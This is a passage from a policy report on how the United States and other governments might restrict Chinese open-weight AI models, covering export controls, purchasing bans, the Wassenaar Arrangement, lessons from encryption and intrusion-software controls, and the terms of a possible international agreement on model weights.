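In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies accused of distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with US-controlled goods, software or technology. Uren thought listings seemed certain. By mid-October the administration had made no listings in response to distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

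Adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but Americans could still download Kimi K3, because receiving a file from China is not an export. Being on the list has not stopped Z.AI, which BIS added in January 2025, from publishing some of the best open-weight models. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a developer at all, but the developer's American customers could argue that weights are informational materials, which the emergency powers act exempts.

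The Commerce Department's rules on foreign information technology, which it used against Kaspersky, are a better fit because they cover imports. But the department had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models by mid-October.

Hosting companies are probably the most useful point of control for the largest models, because few users have the chips to run them. A host can also add safeguards that a private copy lacks. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls, agrees that the companies providing access are often in the best position to act. The administration has considered making hosts liable, but if the liability were too heavy, hosts would drop the models and some customers would move to foreign hosts with fewer safeguards.

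Websites such as Hugging Face could also stop offering the files. That would inconvenience ordinary users, but other websites could offer the same files.

Congress has concentrated on government purchasing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would forbid federal agencies to buy or use models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. The ban would also cover models that take a substantial part of their weights or training from a prohibited model, so an American company could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming Alibaba's Qwen.

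A purchasing ban can influence the wider market, because a supplier may not want to maintain one product for the government and another for everyone else. To comply, the supplier would need to know which model its software is built on. Mandatory labels of origin would make this easier and let private customers decide for themselves. But a company that fine-tunes or distills a Chinese model can hide the model's origin, and a label doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

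| Measure | What it could do about a Chinese open-weight model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | Delay the next model | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Protection against distillation | Make the next model harder to train | Adopted voluntarily by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Entity List designation over distillation | Restrict the developer's access to American technology | Threatened in July, not used by mid-October |
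| Rules on foreign information technology | Stop American companies from selling or hosting the model | Power exists, but no general ban by mid-October |
| Security guarantees and liability for hosts | Make hosts add safeguards or drop the model | Considered |
| Federal purchasing bans | Keep the model out of government systems | Proposed in two bills |
| Origin labels | Tell customers where the model came from | An option, not part of either purchasing bill as described |

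### How far developers can work around the controls

Chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building models a few months behind the frontier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers are adapting with more efficient algorithms and models. DeepSeek is its main example. A more recent example is GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in late November with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion.

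Efficiency gains do not cancel out the chip controls. American developers can use the same techniques on more chips, so the gap may remain even as both sides improve. But efficiency gains also help Chinese models reach any given ability sooner. That matters to a government that fears a particular one, because a model may become dangerous while still well behind the frontier.

Smuggling weakens the controls too. If chips cost $30,000 each, the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites moved about 5,300 of them. That many could train a strong model, so customs officers would have to catch most large shipments to keep a determined developer from getting enough.

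Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Just Security similarly argues that they provide time but don't decide who leads in AI. Controls may still be useful against dangerous weights, because a government that wants time to fix software flaws may need only a delay.

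Webster has observed that a shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their model weights, because customers can then run the models themselves. Taking away the chips these companies rent strengthens that reason. The November rule could therefore lead to fewer Chinese frontier models but a larger share of open ones.

None of these measures affects weights that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3's. A ban on using them would mostly stop people who obey the law, including defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the malicious commands it needed to examine. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

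### Why acting alone usually takes partners

The United States could not have kept advanced chips from China by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools. If any of these suppliers sold freely to China, Chinese factories could replace the chips that American law keeps out.

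The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. When Washington restricted a wider range of equipment in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan did not agree to similar limits until the following January. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Although both governments were friendly and the delay lasted less than a year, Chinese factories had time to stock up on a large amount of equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

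The United States has ways to press its partners. American export law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology under the foreign direct product rule (discussed in Cremean, 2026). In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls, which gave governments a reason to keep those controls.

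The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats foreign chip factories in a similar way. Some Chinese companies had used shell companies to order chips they could not legally buy, so BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, made factories presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show this. BIS can write such a rule alone, but it relies on TSMC to check its customers and on Taiwanese officials to tolerate American law being applied in Taiwan. To control rented chips, it needs similar help from Malaysia, which plans to alert data centres to companies on American blacklists.

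China can also press the United States to drop a control by retaliating. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, to stop those organisations from buying through subsidiaries. The following month China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. After President Trump met President Xi, each side agreed to suspend its measure (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The United States had imposed its restriction alone and kept it in force for only six weeks. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it.

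## What countries have agreed and what a common approach would need

The November 2025 truce settled a trade dispute but set no common rule for model weights. Governments have tested models together and signed statements of principle, but neither commits them to restricting weights. Older agreements on sensitive exports show what happens when countries try to agree on restrictions.

### Four degrees of agreement

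Shared testing is the least demanding kind of agreement. Governments run the same tests on a model and exchange the results, and each decides alone what to do about them. American and British evaluators did this with Kimi K3. Shared testing can show several governments the same danger at once, though it can't stop a release.

Governments could also agree on thresholds, meaning the test results or amounts of computing at which a model is considered dangerous enough for special treatment. Developers would then face the same thresholds in every country that agreed, and one government could point out that another had ignored a threshold both had accepted. But crossing a threshold would have no legal consequence for a developer until national law attached one.

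With matching licence rules, each government requires a licence for the same transfers under its own law. This would work fairly well for private sales of closed weights, because a buyer who couldn't get them from developers in California would face the same licence requirement in Paris or Tokyo. It would affect open release only if every country with a capable developer joined and stopped exempting published weights.

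A treaty with verification would legally bind governments and let them check on each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none ever has. A treaty on model weights could reassure a government that its rival was not secretly preparing a release, but it would take by far the longest to negotiate.

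### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

Matching licence rules already exist for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to its *About Us* page, it replaced COCOM, a Cold War body through which Western countries kept technology from the Soviet bloc. It began work in 1996 with 33 countries and now has 42, including the United States, Britain, Japan, India and Russia, but not China.

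Wassenaar members agree on lists of items to control, and each then writes the lists into its own law. Britain, for example, updated its military list in 2025 through the regulations described in the UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025). The WTO calls Wassenaar decisions "politically binding", but no court enforces them. Each government decides whether to grant a licence, and no other member can veto the sale. Members report certain transfers and refusals every six months.

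Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its lists only by consensus, so one member can block an addition, as Russia has done repeatedly since it invaded Ukraine. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, members still manage small updates. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions lasers, cameras and parachutes among the revised entries, but not AI. Russia has also kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members can't easily expel Russia because, as WorldECR (2024) reports, it would not vote for its own removal.

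China has never applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, a diplomat in Vienna told the South China Morning Post in an article republished by The Star (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026). China held five rounds of talks with the group, the last in 2008, and has copied parts of its lists, including controls on drones. It could do the same with an entry for model weights. But Chinese officials have accused some countries of trying to turn export control groups into "a new COCOM", so they may be reluctant to adopt an AI rule they had no part in writing.

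Even with Russia's consent, a new entry would not affect open release, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software and technology "in the public domain". Members have copied this exemption into their own laws, and the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) repeats it for technology almost word for word.

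Members also consider whether buyers can get an item from countries outside the group. This criterion would make it hard to justify listing any closed model that is no better than the latest Chinese open-weight one. An entry might therefore cover only the few closed models that are better, much like the American control of January 2025.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control software that anyone can copy. During the Cold War they treated strong encryption as military equipment, and the United States kept it on its munitions list. By the early 1990s ordinary companies needed encryption to protect payments and messages online.

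American officials made it easy to export encryption programs with short keys, usually 40 bits. An attacker trying every 40-bit key must test up to 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

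The controls did not keep strong encryption in the country either. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. His company later printed the source code of a new version in books, which the export rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program.

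In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. The administration wanted other countries to favour products with key recovery, but the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement refused.

In December 1998 the members agreed to lift controls on most products with keys of up to 56 bits and to control mass-market products above 64 bits. The 64-bit limit lasted two years. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, so American companies could argue that export controls lost them sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after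 a technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they told the government where it was.

The restrictions were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also left Americans less secure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the weak keys designed for export 20 years earlier.

Faster computers soon made the key-length threshold obsolete, and a compute threshold for AI models could age in much the same way. The encryption controls also failed because the technology had many suppliers. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program alone, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so governments could probably control the newest weights for longer. Once someone published the weights, however, they would spread at least as easily as PGP did.

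### Intrusion software after 2013

The Wassenaar members ran into a different problem when they tried to control hacking tools. Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had been selling governments software for breaking into phones and computers, and researchers found some of it on the devices of journalists and activists. Britain proposed controls on what the members called intrusion software, and they added them in December 2013.

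They defined intrusion software roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract or change data, or to make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, since a victim might carry it across a border on an infected laptop.

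The last category caused most of the problems. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's product and sends the company an explanation of the flaw, along with code that shows how to exploit it. The code may fit the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation may count as technology for developing it. Under a broad reading, the researcher would have needed an export licence to report the flaw.

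The EU put the controls into force at the end of 2014. When BIS proposed its own version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn HP withdrew as the main sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was worried about the legal complications of moving research on software flaws across borders.

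The United States withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. BIS's new rule, published in October 2021, took effect the following March, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The controls also did little to make countries agree on which customers to approve. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the next year. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

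An entry for AI models that can find software flaws could easily repeat the 2013 mistake, because defenders use the same skill every day. Negotiators should consult security researchers and write the exemptions before they agree on a control. They could not exempt defenders from a restriction on publishing weights without exempting everybody, but they could let a developer share the weights privately with security teams in other countries, as long as the teams kept them secure.

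### Matching controls without consensus

Because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar control lists, some members adopt the controls they discussed there under their own laws, with nearly identical wording. Britain's controls on quantum computers and chip technology in April 2024 were an early example. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have since done the same. This needed no treaty, and most of the governments already had the legal power. Global Affairs Canada's control list, for instance, combines international commitments with some Canadian controls.

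In September 2024 BIS gave other governments a reason to match its export controls. It required licences to export quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and other advanced items, but created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Companies in those countries could then buy the items from the United States without waiting for a licence.

The same method could work for closed weights. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea could each list weights above a common threshold, let companies that meet a common security standard move them freely within the group, and require a licence to export them anywhere else. A developer could not then avoid its home country's control by sending the weights to a subsidiary in another member country and exporting them from there.

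A common approach among friendly countries could begin within a year or two and would not need Russia or China. It would strengthen the restrictions on private transfers, but Chinese developers could still publish their model weights. The group would also find it hard to require licences for publication, because each country would need to overcome its own exemption for public material, and the United States might also face a First Amendment challenge.

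### What existing forums have said

The network of AI safety institutes has made the most progress on shared testing. Its ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for their first joint test. Open weights let every institute run the same model and check the others' results. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety institutes" in the network's name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science". China is not a member, and the network has no power to delay a release.

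The AI summits came closer to agreeing on shared thresholds. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the main declaration there set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

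In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code asks companies to test their models before and during deployment and to secure the weights. It covers theft reasonably well but lets each company decide whether a model is safe enough to publish.

The United Nations General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, whose first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue covers open models but excludes military uses of AI, which would make it an awkward place to discuss models that can help make weapons. American officials also distrust the process. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised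 control over AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's activity at the UN as an offensive, which shows how easily Washington could see a Chinese proposal as a bid for advantage.

China and the United States agreed on some language about open models in July 2026, when ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum met in Chengdu, China, and issued a joint statement. In it, APEC (2026) encourages its members to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". A separate APEC forum on AI used the same words.

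However, the statement does not define strong security assurance. A developer could read the term as a call for clean code and protection against tampering, or for testing for dangerous abilities before publishing. The ministers also acknowledged that members had different approaches to AI policy. The statement mainly shows that both governments can accept a condition on openness, at least when no one is required to apply it.

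A week earlier, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to finance development. They say the new organisation mainly offers access to models. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts it with Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Neither group's main purpose is to restrict weights, and both could make a common approach harder if membership comes to mean choosing a side.

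### China's offer to talk

On 16 October, the day China published its draft export rules, a commerce ministry spokesperson said Beijing wanted to talk and cooperate with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. The spokesperson said the talks should rest on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for members of the Shanghai organisation when they work together on training, technology and rules.

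President Xi ended his July speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can mean the state's control over technology and information, as well as preventing an AI system from acting against human wishes. Negotiators could therefore agree on the phrase "loss of control" but disagree about which models it covers.

The offer is worth testing because some Chinese experts worry about the same model abilities that worry American officials. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the scholar Huang Li for a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed registration for basic open models, security reviews and export controls for frontier ones, and little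 or no open release for technology central to national security.

These are scholars' suggestions, and the October draft was much more lenient. "Equality and mutual benefit" probably also means that Beijing would bring up American chip controls, which Washington treats as one of its main advantages. A narrow agreement may be easier to reach. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by saying so, but China would lose one of its main ways of winning users abroad if it agreed to limit the publication of weights.

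### What negotiators would have to settle

Countries would first need to decide which models the agreement covers. The American rule of January 2025 and China's draft both use 10^26 training operations, so that number would be the easiest starting point, but it would not stay useful for long. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold but just as dangerous.

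A threshold based on tests would match a model's danger more closely than one based on computing power. Governments might agree to restrict any model that can complete a long attack on a defended network without human help, whatever its size. They could still use computing power to decide which models to test, since they can estimate it before training begins. They would also need a way to update the tests without renegotiating the whole agreement.

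Publication is hard to define. A developer might let people download a model only after they fill in a form, or send it to 10,000 "trusted partners". Under the Wassenaar definition, copyright restrictions alone do not take an item out of the public domain. Kimi K3's licence goes further by setting conditions for large hosting companies, but anyone can download the model, so it would be strange to treat it as unpublished. A better test would be whether the developer can still control who receives a copy.

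The agreement should also cover modified copies, or a developer could publish a slightly fine-tuned version of a restricted model. It would also need a rule for leaks. If thieves post a model's weights online, a common security standard and a duty to report thefts quickly would help other governments judge whether the developer was careless or somebody let it happen on purpose.

A first agreement could probably leave out hosted access. China's draft doesn't restrict it, and a host can already block a dangerous user. The difficulty is distillation (training one model on another's answers), which American companies want to stop and Chinese developers have less reason to give up. Negotiators could leave that dispute for separate talks, but American companies might object that Chinese developers could keep using American models' answers to catch up.

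The United States and China are unlikely to give each other the weights of unreleased frontier models for testing. Foreign evaluators could use hosted access instead, which would let them measure what a model can do but not how easily someone with the weights could remove its safeguards. Each country might therefore run the safeguard tests itself, using a shared method, and let foreign experts observe.

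The governments would also need to agree on a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, during which any of them could object. If a single objection could block a release, a government could use its objection to hurt a foreign competitor. If the developer's own government made the final decision instead, the others would at least have time to warn it and prepare their defences.

If a model's weights were published in breach of an agreement, other governments would notice almost at once, because a public release can't be kept secret. By then it would be too late to recall the weights, so a treaty that aimed to prevent releases would have to let inspectors examine training.

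Training on this scale is difficult to hide. A developer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment might use around 45 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could look for data centres of this size, check chip sales and ask operators for records. A small fine-tuning run or a private transfer of finished weights, which fit on one hard drive, would be much harder to detect. Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal secrets.

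Finally, the agreement would need to offer something to countries without frontier models. Otherwise most of the world would have little reason to support it, and some of those countries might host weights that others had banned. Options include guaranteed hosted access, shared computing power, help with cyber defence, and open release of restricted models once other countries have had time to prepare.

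### Whether an agreement would entrench the leaders

Critics of such an agreement can reasonably say that it would let the countries with the best models decide what everyone else may own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced a similar complaint for decades. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the rest agreed to forgo them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Many of the others think the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

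Many national AI projects depend on open weights published by others. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, including 50 that develop large language models. Of the 40 model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so more than half depend at least partly on open weights.

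Hosted access would not fully replace those weights. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese experts value having a copy partly because the government and the army can test and fine-tune it on classified data. Independence from a supplier probably matters even more in Brazil or Kenya, because a less powerful country has fewer ways to retaliate if it loses access.

A badly designed agreement could also lead countries to look for suppliers that had not signed it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the American rule of January 2025 gave countries outside the most trusted group a reason to turn to open-source models, because the controls did not apply to published weights. An agreement that ranked countries by how much their governments trusted each other could have the same effect on those ranked lowest.

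One reply is that relying on foreign open weights also creates dependence. Lawfare compares these weights to the subsidised equipment Chinese companies used to build telecoms networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some control over it. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese scholar who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them.

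China's draft rules have made that dependence more obvious. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's support for open-weight models. The Straits Times reported that foreign start-ups and research institutions were anxious that China might cut off their access. They could keep the copies they had, but those would gradually fall behind newer models. A country without its own frontier models may therefore be safer with a written promise of access than with the goodwill of a few Chinese companies.

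That reply works only if the promise is credible. The United States switched off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in a few hours, and Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that the order unnerved executives in the American programme for exporting AI. A credible access guarantee would have to specify when a supplier could suspend service, require notice except in an emergency, and let the customer appeal to someone other than the supplier's government. Even then, a hospital that needed to work without an internet connection would want its own copy of the model.

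Advocates can also propose a narrow agreement, covering only models that fail an agreed test for severe danger, such as the ability to attack a power grid. Countries could still download nearly all the models they use now, and few national projects would need the restricted ones. Poorer countries would be badly exposed if someone published a restricted model, because many of their hospitals and utilities run old software and have few security staff. They have a strong interest in delaying publication, provided the delay comes with help to fix their systems.

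The thresholds could gradually be lowered, though, as the leading countries found new reasons to restrict their competitors. Countries without frontier models would need a vote on the thresholds and access to the test results, and each restriction should expire unless the members renew it. The leading countries might resist sharing that power, but the agreement would deserve much of the criticism if they didn't.

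Middle-sized powers could also try to depend less on the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some choice. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware. It would work only if the countries agreed on common standards for buying and using AI, so that they could combine their purchasing power. They would still need somebody else to publish good weights unless they also trained their own frontier models.
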